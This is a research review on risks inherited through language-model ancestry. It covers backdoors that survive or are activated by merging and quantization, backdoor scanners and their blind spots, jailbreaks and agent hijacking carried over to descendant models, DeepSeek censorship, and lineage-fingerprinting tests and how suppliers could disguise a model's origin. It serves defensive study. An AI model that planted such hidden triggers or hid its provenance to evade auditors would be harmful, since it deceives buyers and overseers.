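so if *a* contains a backdoor, only a third of that change remains. *BadJudge* (2025) gives dilution as the reason why merging can serve as a defence.

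In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a compromised version of Llama-3-8B with clean ones. A simple backdoor that had worked every time in the parent never worked in the merged model, whichever of four merging methods they used. A backdoor built to survive merging still worked 92 to 100% of the time and had little effect on normal performance. A cruder attack, adapted from research on image models, also reached a 100% success rate, but accuracy on one task fell to about 51%, compared with 78% for a clean merge.

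Merging can also activate a backdoor. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed one that has no effect in the parent model, even when the trigger is present, until someone merges that parent with other models built from the same base. A website that scanned the parent before publishing it would find nothing. The researchers argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce this condition by chance, which makes it a risk mainly from hostile suppliers. They counted more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Hugging Face, so such a backdoor could reach many users. Buyers of a merge need tests of the merged model itself as well as a list of all its parents.

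Quantization creates a similar gap between the model someone tests and the model someone runs. Many slightly different weights round to the same stored number, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical after rounding. A supplier could exploit this to publish a model that passes tests but behaves maliciously once the user quantizes it. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends such attacks to agents and traces their use on language models to 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues. In one example from *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), a translation model did not confuse friend and foe at its original precision, but swapped them in up to 85% of tests after quantization.

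*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) and *ReQOR* (2026) both propose repairs, and the *ReQOR* method works even if the defender doesn't know which attack was used. A simpler precaution is to test the version of the model that the buyer will use. In many of these attacks quantization itself is the trigger, so the bad behaviour is fully active in the compressed model, where ordinary tests have a fair chance of finding it. An ordinary backdoor with a secret trigger is harder to catch, and it would probably survive quantization, because quantization is meant to change a model's behaviour as little as possible.

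### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

The most useful test of detection comes from Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Its scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. It needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner first prompts the model in a way that often makes it repeat memorised training data, and collects the fragments that recur. It then adds each fragment to ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as answers that suddenly become more predictable. Finally, it checks whether any of the best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

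The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that produce insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors with a fixed output, a buyer can use the results to update an earlier estimate:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × P(clean scan | backdoor) / P(clean scan | no backdoor) ≈ odds before × 0.12.

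A buyer who had put the chance of such a backdoor at 1% should lower it to roughly 0.1% after a clean scan. Ancestry still matters after the scan because it helps set the buyer's initial estimate. If two models both pass, the one whose weights came through an unknown uploader is still riskier.

This calculation applies only to backdoors like those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed phrases, and that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context or train the model to react only to the exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the compromised model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full procedure, but the result casts doubt on its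 first step for triggers of this kind.

Other methods have had mixed results. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports a search through possible trigger words in six models with up to 70 billion weights. The search ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag a compromised model but none reliably finds the backdoor itself. Testers who search for a backdoor are more likely to find a jailbreak instead, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

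An auditor may be able to read a trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the models were small, and the method failed when the attacker had adapted to it.

Customers who can only send questions to a hosted model have fewer options for finding backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested feeding a model's answers back to it as new questions. This set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting question, compared with 1 of 120 when the researchers repeated the same question.

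An operator can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) separated triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, even with a complex trigger on which two other detectors did little better than chance. Such monitoring could limit the harm from a backdoor that earlier tests missed.

### Known cases

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, so none is a documented case of a state or a major developer hiding one in a released model. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code on politically sensitive prompts looks somewhat like a triggered behaviour, but the resemblance alone does not show that anyone planted it.

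The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a well-made one would be hard to find and its maker would have good reason to keep quiet. Without known cases, nobody can use these studies to calculate how often suppliers plant backdoors, or whether Chinese suppliers do so more often than American ones. A government may still decide that a particular supplier has the motive and the opportunity to plant one. That is a judgement about the supplier, and the experiments support only the part about opportunity. Chang and colleagues point out that a new round of training or a new publisher's name does not prove that a model is independent of its ancestors.

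### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A base model can also pass on weaknesses that its developer never intended. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight public chat models separately on each of five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and programming, producing 40 descendants. They then tested jailbreaks developed on the original models against these descendants. Jailbreaks developed on a descendant's own ancestor worked much better than those developed on an unrelated model.

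A well-known automated attack kept between a third and a little over half of its success when the researchers developed it on the ancestor instead of the descendant. A new method they designed for this situation did far better. Averaged over each base model's five descendants, it succeeded with 63 to 89% of 100 harmful requests, although the attacker never queried the target while preparing the attack. Methods that did not use the ancestor mostly stayed below 25%. The team could also use the activity inside one ancestor to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would work on a descendant. The weakness thus seems to lie in structure that ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place.

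This is stronger evidence for ancestry as a risk indicator than the work on backdoors, because it does not depend on a hostile supplier. Any developer that builds on a public model gives attackers a close relative of its product to practise on. The base model's nationality matters much less. Four of Tan's eight models came from American companies and four from Chinese ones, and attacks carried over to descendants of all eight. The average success rate was higher for the Chinese group, at 83% compared with 69%, but descendants of Llama 3 were more vulnerable than those of Alibaba's first Qwen model. Four older models from each country are too few to support a general comparison. A buyer would learn more by testing the product against attacks known to work on the base model.

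Publicly disclosing a model's ancestry could help attackers, since the attacker in this study had to know which base model the target came from. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the information to buyers and regulators in confidence. But secrecy protects the product only as long as outsiders cannot work out its ancestry.

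## DeepSeek-R1 and its descendants: censorship and security

Researchers added most of the traits in the experiments described so far. DeepSeek-R1 has traits that came from its developer's ordinary training, including a tendency to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. Researchers have looked for these traits in several of its descendants.

"DeepSeek" can refer to the company's app, the original R1 weights, the models distilled from R1, or versions that other companies have retrained. Test results for one may not apply to the others.

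### The app and the original weights

DeepSeek's app censors answers in two ways. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor questions and answers and can interrupt or overwrite a reply. The model itself has also learned to avoid certain subjects. A company that downloads the weights gets this learned avoidance but not the filters.

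In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested how much censorship the weights contain. They collected questions about 96 sensitive subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the ones that R1 censored, about 10,000. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped the reasoning for these questions. In 97% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, and in the rest it refused outright.

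The researchers selected questions that R1 censored, so this collection cannot show how often it does so. They therefore wrote 30 new questions on each subject, and R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the 96 subjects. It censored nearly all of the original questions when they were translated into Chinese, but only 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

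Business users will meet this behaviour less often. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, and none by other models. Three DeepSeek models accounted for 15 of the 18, each refusing the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals are a minor nuisance for most firms but a serious problem for one that analyses Chinese state companies.

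The organisation that hosts the weights can also affect a model's answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects. R1's answers differed clearly from those of a mostly Western group of models, while the answers of a version hosted by Amazon did not. If Amazon was running the original weights, something in its setup must have caused the difference.

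One possibility is the way the software starts the model's reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, R1 answered about 98% of the questions it had censored. A host whose software always starts the reasoning for the model might remove much of the censorship unintentionally.

### What reached the distilled models

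Naseh and colleagues put the same questions to several related models.

| Model | Starting weights | Share of questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100%, because the researchers selected the questions this way |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Four distilled Qwen models | Alibaba | 0.26–0.30% |
| Two distilled Llama models | Meta | 0.15–0.25% |
| QwQ-32B, Alibaba's own reasoning model | Alibaba | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |

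Almost all of R1's censorship disappeared in distillation. Whether the base model was Chinese or American made hardly any difference. The 7B Qwen model censored 29 questions and the 8B Llama model censored 25. DeepSeek had trained both on the same samples, so this is close to a controlled comparison.

Few studies make that comparison deliberately, even in 2026. Most compare finished models that different companies trained in different ways, so they cannot separate the effect of the base model from that of everything done to it afterwards. Tan and colleagues gave Chinese and American models the same further training, but they measured jailbreaks, and attacks carried over from both groups.

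In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found more censorship in the distilled models. They wrote the opening of a model's reasoning so that it would go on to list forbidden subjects. They then tested each subject with ordinary requests and counted it as forbidden if the model refused at least half of them. The distilled Llama-70B refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, human rights and the Chinese political system, among other subjects, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek had started from, did not.

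These results conflict less than they seem to, because Rager and colleagues searched for forbidden subjects, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often a model censored a fixed set of questions. The software may also have mattered. In Rager's tests, the distilled model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, so a setup that reliably started the reasoning could have hidden most of them. Neither paper tests this explanation.

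*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found the same skipped reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from which NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B. NVIDIA's model could therefore have inherited some censorship, but NVIDIA's own training may have removed it.

The Llama result is good evidence that censorship can pass from one model to another through training text. The distilled model started from the weights of Meta's model, which answered the questions, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training samples. Naseh and colleagues suspect that a few censored answers had slipped into those samples. The data DeepSeek took from V3's pipeline is a plausible source, because V3 censors some of the same questions.

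Fine-tuning on a few censored answers can teach a model to censor. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the combined set. With ten added answers, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. The censorship also spread to other sensitive subjects. The model's scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at standard benchmarks would have missed the problem.

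A developer that starts from Qwen instead of R1 may inherit more or less censorship depending on which version it chooses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compared the internal activity of Qwen2.5's base model with that of the chat model, which Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. The researchers trained the base model to match the chat model on harmless text. The two still differed sharply on China-sensitive subjects, while a pair of Llama 2 models did not. This suggests that Alibaba added much of the censorship after training the base model. If so, a descendant of the base model has less censorship to inherit than a descendant of the chat model, but a supplier could accurately describe either as "based on Qwen2.5".

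### Attempts to remove the censorship

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer censored questions and published the result as R1 1776, named for the year of American independence. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts in several languages. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than a thousand examples in which people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive.

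Outside tests of the full-sized model support Perplexity's claim that it removed the refusals. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all of their roughly 10,000 questions and found no censored answers. But its answers may be less accurate than R1's. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. For 600 questions, the researchers compared R1 1776's answers with those the original R1 gave after they had started its reasoning for it. One language model used as a judge rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. These percentages reflect choices between pairs of answers, so they do not give an error rate for either model.

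At full precision, the smaller R1 1776-70B, which Perplexity made from DeepSeek's distilled Llama-70B, refused none of the Chinese political subjects that Rager and colleagues tested. After quantization to eight bits, it again refused requests in ten groups of subjects. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it skipped its reasoning and said it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's paid service had been running the quantized version, although Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision one. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

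Nobody seems to have planned this. Perplexity's training may have changed the relevant weights so little that rounding partly undid it. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they design a backdoor to appear after quantization. Here, an ordinary trait passed through training text into weights from Meta, survived retraining by a second American company, and reached paying customers of a product advertised as free of it. A rule based on the nationality of the publisher, or of the company that trained the original weights, would have missed it.

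Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service but did not see the problem. They tested the larger model, possibly after the fix.

Microsoft also retrained R1. Its model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, describes training on about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where R1 was biased, and on 110,000 safety examples from the American open model Tulu 3. Microsoft then tested the model on 3,300 previously censored prompts in 11 languages. The card says that it "blocked" 99.3% of them, evidently a slip for "answered", since the card presents this as a success that matched R1 1776. The new model also produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776, and kept R1's general reasoning ability. These are Microsoft's own results, but they suggest that a later developer can both remove the censorship and repair weak safety training.

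### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models. Its best-known results come from September 2025, when it compared R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

| Model and date of report | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Official Chinese narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
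| DeepSeek, September 2025 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94%, and the American models with 8% | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | No result published | No result published | The model agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
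| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | None of 31 public attacks succeeded | The model refused most malicious cyber requests, but answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models | No result published |

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes hijacked agents that, in a simulation, sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. For the comparison, CAISI used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so its choice did not exaggerate the gap.

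The choice of American models is more questionable. CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, of which only gpt-oss has open weights. It included no models from other Chinese companies or from third countries, so the results cannot show whether the gap comes from DeepSeek's training, from open-weight developers' habits or from something common to Chinese models. A comparison of one Chinese company with two American ones also cannot support a claim about all foreign AI, such as US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

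NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later CAISI report on a model from a Beijing company, is better evidence on that point. It reports that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. The model also withstood more attempts by an automated attacker than they did, though fewer than the closed American models. However, it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. A Chinese developer can evidently build a model that resists hijacking well but still leave other safeguards weak.

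CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, so these results concern the weights, not Z.ai's own service. In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' additional filters on but ran the Chinese models without any. This is a fair comparison for a buyer choosing between a hosted American service and a Chinese model on its own servers. It is less useful for judging the weights, because part of the American models' advantage may have come from the filters. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

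The rates of agreement with official narratives are lower than the fourfold difference might suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one dataset V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found a larger gap between the two languages in a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then, so the scores are not directly comparable with the September results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers capability and cost but not censorship.

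### Insecure code on sensitive subjects

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that mentioning certain political subjects made R1 write less secure code. The researchers tested the original weights, without the app's filters. They wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its being a financial institution or based in Taiwan. They tried 121 combinations of details, sent every prompt five times, and had a language model rate the security of the code. The ratings identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

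R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost never refused. R1 sometimes refused after it had planned the whole program in its reasoning.

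R1 did not write vulnerable code unusually often when prompts contained no sensitive subject. Lawfare reports that a Western open model did so in 16% of the baseline tests.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination of details produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the answers were independent, and the baseline also came from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference would be

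√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 8.2 points is about 2.2 times that. Among 120 comparisons, one or two increases this large would be expected by chance even if the details had no effect. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is the pattern: it found significant increases for several subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and random variation would be unlikely to pick out that group.

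CrowdStrike sells security products, and its report does not name the Western models or give results for every combination. Lawfare and an article from the think tank CEIAS repeat its figures without replicating the tests. A buyer should therefore treat the size of the effect as one vendor's estimate.

The Llama-70B model distilled from R1 behaved much like R1 and was often more extreme. CrowdStrike also tested a Western model with 70 billion weights but did not name it, so readers cannot tell whether it was the Llama model DeepSeek started from. If it was, comparing it with the distilled model would show what distillation added.

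### Weights, imitation or weak safety training

A descendant may inherit these traits through its weights, learn them from an ancestor's text, or have them because its developer did too little safety training, which could happen in any country.

Chinese regulation is the obvious candidate for the source of R1's own censorship, which neither kind of inheritance explains. Pan and Xu's 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested this explanation against alternatives by asking nine models 145 political questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the five American models refused at most 2.8%. A model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question. This is evidence against gaps in Chinese-language training data as the main cause.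 The difference between countries also shrank on less sensitive subjects, which makes technical limits or customer preferences less likely as the main explanation. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Training data can slant a model's answers towards Beijing even when the model has no Chinese ancestor. In the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An evaluator who finds such a slant in a new model therefore cannot assume that the model descends from a Chinese one.

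Chinese models also differ greatly from each other. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) asked four of them about politics in 37 countries and territories, and measured how often official Chinese positions replaced an answer to the question. On the ten most affected topics, this happened in 41% of English answers from Kimi K2.5 and 35% from DeepSeek V3.2, but only about 14% from Qwen 3.5 and 8% from GLM-5. In Mandarin, GLM-5's rate rose to 62%, while Qwen's stayed at about 14%. Yet on countries' policies towards Taiwan, Qwen had the highest rate of the four in English. Some of these differences may come from the hosts, because the study used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. Even so, "Chinese ancestry" is too broad a category to predict how a descendant will answer.

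The evidence supports the view that descendants can inherit censorship through either training text or weights. Text best explains the censorship in the distilled Llama model, because its parent did not have the trait. Weights best explain the censorship that returned in the quantized R1 1776-70B, because Perplexity had trained that model not to censor. In both cases, a buyer who knew the immediate parent would have known what to test for.

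Weak safety training fits the hijacking and jailbreak results better. GLM-5.2, also from a Chinese developer, did much better on hijacking, and Microsoft's retraining made R1 less harmful. American models have had similar weaknesses. NIST had earlier attacked agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models, and succeeded much more often once testers tailored their attacks to it. CAISI's published comparison covered only DeepSeek's own models, not those that others had retrained, so its 94% figure is a reason to test a descendant but doesn't predict how that descendant will perform.

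A low rate of compliance with harmful requests does not guarantee good safety training. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. But some of them also avoided factual statements critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests, so part of their apparent caution was censorship. If a later developer removes that censorship, the descendant may become more honest but look less safe on that test.

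CrowdStrike's result is the hardest to classify. The company thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association spread to its code. If the effect in the distilled Llama model is real, the association probably reached that model through text. An evaluator who tested it only with political questions could then find little censorship and miss the insecure code.

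## Nemotron and Qwen: detecting ancestry in finished models

Knowing a model's ancestry helps a buyer decide what to test for, but the buyer usually has to rely on the supplier's account of it. Model cards are voluntary, and anyone can copy weights and publish them under a new name. A buyer can check a claim about ancestry only if ancestry leaves measurable traces in the finished model. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a good place to look for such traces because NVIDIA has documented their starting weights. Some started from Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models, and some from weights NVIDIA trained itself.

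### Two fingerprints

In August 2026 Chang and colleagues compared these models using two fingerprints, one taken from the weights and one from the outputs.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit provides the first. It calculates five signals from the weights of two models and combines them into one similarity score. The score leaves out the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because unrelated developers often use the same one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, which share a tokenizer but no weights.

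VAIL's method provides the second. It gives every model the same tokens and records the logits, the raw scores the model assigns to each possible next token. It then uses these scores to build a linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into outputs. The fingerprint consists of the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which summarise how strongly it amplifies different patterns in its input. Chang and colleagues call this a behavioural fingerprint, but the method needs the logits, so a customer who receives only text from a hosted service could not make one.

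### How closely Nemotron resembles Qwen

For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed the most similar models in a catalogue: the nearest 100 of 1,159 for VAIL and the nearest 15 of 184 for Cisco. They counted how many of these neighbours were Qwen models and compared the result with Qwen's share of the whole catalogue:

enrichment = average Qwen share of the neighbourhoods / Qwen share of the catalogue.

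An enrichment of 1 means Qwen models appear as often as they would by chance. In VAIL's data, Qwen models made up 28.1% of the neighbourhoods of Qwen-based Nemotrons and 14.9% of the catalogue, so the enrichment is 28.1/14.9 ≈ 1.89.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by outputs (VAIL) | Enrichment | Qwen share by weights (Cisco) | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% (27 models) | 1.89 | 20.9% (22 models) | 1.74 |
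| NVIDIA's own | 20.4% (10 models) | 1.37 | 11.9% (9 models) | 0.99 |
| Llama | 3.9% (9 models) | 0.26 | 0.0% (6 models) | 0.00 |
| All Nemotron models | 21.7% (46 models) | 1.46 | 15.3% (37 models) | 1.27 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documentation. To check whether this was a coincidence, the researchers randomly reassigned the models to the groups 100,000 times. Judging by the reported probabilities, only one shuffle produced an ordering as strong as the real one in VAIL's data, and none did in Cisco's. Google's models had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer, so the large number of Qwen models in the catalogues does not explain the result.

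The evidence is weaker for Nemotron as a whole. In Cisco's data, the 95% confidence interval for all 37 models runs from 0.99 to 1.56, which just includes the value expected by chance. For the Qwen-based models alone, it runs from 1.46 to 2.02. A model's starting checkpoint is therefore a much better guide to its relationship to Qwen than the Nemotron name.

The results are also more informative about groups than about any single model, so a buyer could not use the neighbour count to decide which group a particular model belonged to. By Cisco's measure, each Qwen-based Nemotron and each model built on NVIDIA's own weights had between one and five Qwen models among its 15 neighbours. By VAIL's measure, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours. Chang and colleagues did not use the count to assign models to groups. They put AceReason-Nemotron-7B in the Qwen group, for example, because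 of its documentation.

The statistics probably overstate how certain the pattern is, because they count closely related models as separate cases. VAIL's sample, for instance, includes four sizes of OpenReasoning-Nemotron. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that the exact percentages depend on which models are in the catalogues.

Cisco and VAIL also have a stake in the subject, since each developed one of the methods. Cisco warns on its page about the kit that without technical checks, organisations are "trusting claims that no one has validated". The companies' stake is a reason to want independent replication, which is easier for Cisco's half of the study because its kit is open source.

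### A resemblance without shared weights

The models that NVIDIA built on its own weights produce outputs closer to Qwen's than chance would predict, even though their weights show no such similarity.

Synthetic data could explain the difference, since NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to help produce training data. This explanation fits the Llama-based models less well. NVIDIA may have trained some of them on text from Qwen too, but Qwen models filled only 3.9% of their neighbourhoods, not much more than the 2.2% for Meta's own models. Synthetic data may have less influence on a model that starts from another company's finished weights, but the study did not test this.

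Chang and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of training data from chance or from differences between the catalogues or between the fingerprints. The group is also small and varied. It contains ten models in VAIL's data, including several pairs of base and chat versions, and their Qwen shares range from 1% to 38%.

Researchers could help settle the question by training two copies of an NVIDIA base model, one on text from Qwen and the other on similar text from a different source, and comparing their fingerprints. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company publishes datasets and training recipes along with the weights, which makes the experiment easier for outsiders. Until someone runs it, a resemblance in outputs is not enough to refute a supplier's claim that it trained its own weights.

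### Tests that need the weights

A buyer checking one product needs to know how often a test misjudges individual pairs of models, which the enrichment figures do not measure. *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that Cisco's kit classified 96.4% of 111 pairs correctly and missed four related ones. These figures and the summary's other score imply that the kit found 52 of 56 related pairs and raised no false alarms on 55 unrelated ones. The missed pairs involved extreme distillation or major changes to a model's structure.

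Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test whose false-alarm rate the user can set in advance. It relies on the fact that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. If two developers start from different random weights, the fifth unit in one model has no reason to resemble the fifth unit in the other. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves the units in place. The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well their positions agree:

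*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)),

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its match. The value is close to 1 if the units line up and close to 0 if the matches are random. For independent models every order is equally likely, so the researchers can calculate how often a given value would occur by chance.

They applied the test to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

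The test detects shared weights, not shared data. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, the test found no relationship. For the same reason, it treats a student model trained only on a teacher's answers as independent of that teacher. In DeepSeek's distilled models, it should detect descent from Qwen or Llama but not from DeepSeek-R1.

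In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) compare the numbers that represent each token inside two models. Their method made no errors on a public benchmark for detecting related models. Four older methods found between 37.4% and 99.2% of the related pairs when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. Zhang and Goldstein also found no sign of shared weights between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models from different companies.

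Neither method can distinguish a model's parent from a sibling. If a product shares weights with Qwen, its developer may have started from Qwen directly or from someone else's modified version, and a buyer worried about backdoors would want to know which.

A claim that a developer trained a model from scratch is harder to check than a claim about a particular parent, because the tester must compare the model with every plausible ancestor. The initial database for Cisco's kit covered only about 150 base models. Also, only the developer of a closed model such as GPT-4o can compare a product's weights with that model's.

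### Tests that work through an interface

Many customers never receive the weights. For them, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the model's replies. The tester sends the same random prompts to the product and its suspected parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The tester then compares the product with a set of unrelated control models in the same way. If the product agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, the tester reports that the two are related.

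Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. The largest models tested had only four billion weights, so its accuracy on large commercial models is less certain. Most models in the bigger of the two benchmarks were derived from others. A larger share of the reported relationships will be false where derived models are rare.

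Sending more prompts helped the test find more real relationships, but also made it pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of control models matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships in the more varied benchmark were real. For example, a medical model may look like a descendant of another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose.

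*Stemma* (2026), a newer method, also needs only text from the product, but the tester needs access to the suspected parent's logits. It can compare models running under different settings, such as different system instructions.

Occasionally a single peculiarity reveals more about a model's ancestry than thousands of random prompts. Zhang and Goldstein recall that critics accused Llama3-V of copying the Chinese model MiniCPM. The critics asked Llama3-V to read rare ancient inscriptions and compared its answers with the modern Chinese characters. This worked because few other models would have learned to read the inscriptions. On ordinary open-ended questions, models from different developers often give nearly identical answers, so similar prose is poor evidence of ancestry.

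### Retraining, merging and disguise

| Change to the descendant | Tests on weights | Tests through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy retraining | Often still detect the parent | More likely to miss it, as Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge |
| Reordering the internal units | Defeats the first test by Zhu and colleagues, but not their second | No effect, because the answers stay the same |
| Distillation into unrelated weights | Find no shared weights with the teacher | May find a resemblance, but cannot show its cause |
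| Altering answers to mislead a tester | No effect | Can defeat them; *Stemma* assumes that suppliers do not do this |

Zhu and colleagues designed their second test for suppliers who try to hide a model's origin. It uses two sets of measurements of the model's units. A supplier who reordered the units would apparently have to reorder both sets in the same way to keep the model working. If both sets give the same matching between two models, the models are probably related, whatever order their units are in. The test still worked after the researchers replaced individual blocks of a model and retrained them from scratch. However, its false-alarm rate is based on experiments with 141 unrelated pairs of models, whereas the first test has a mathematical guarantee.

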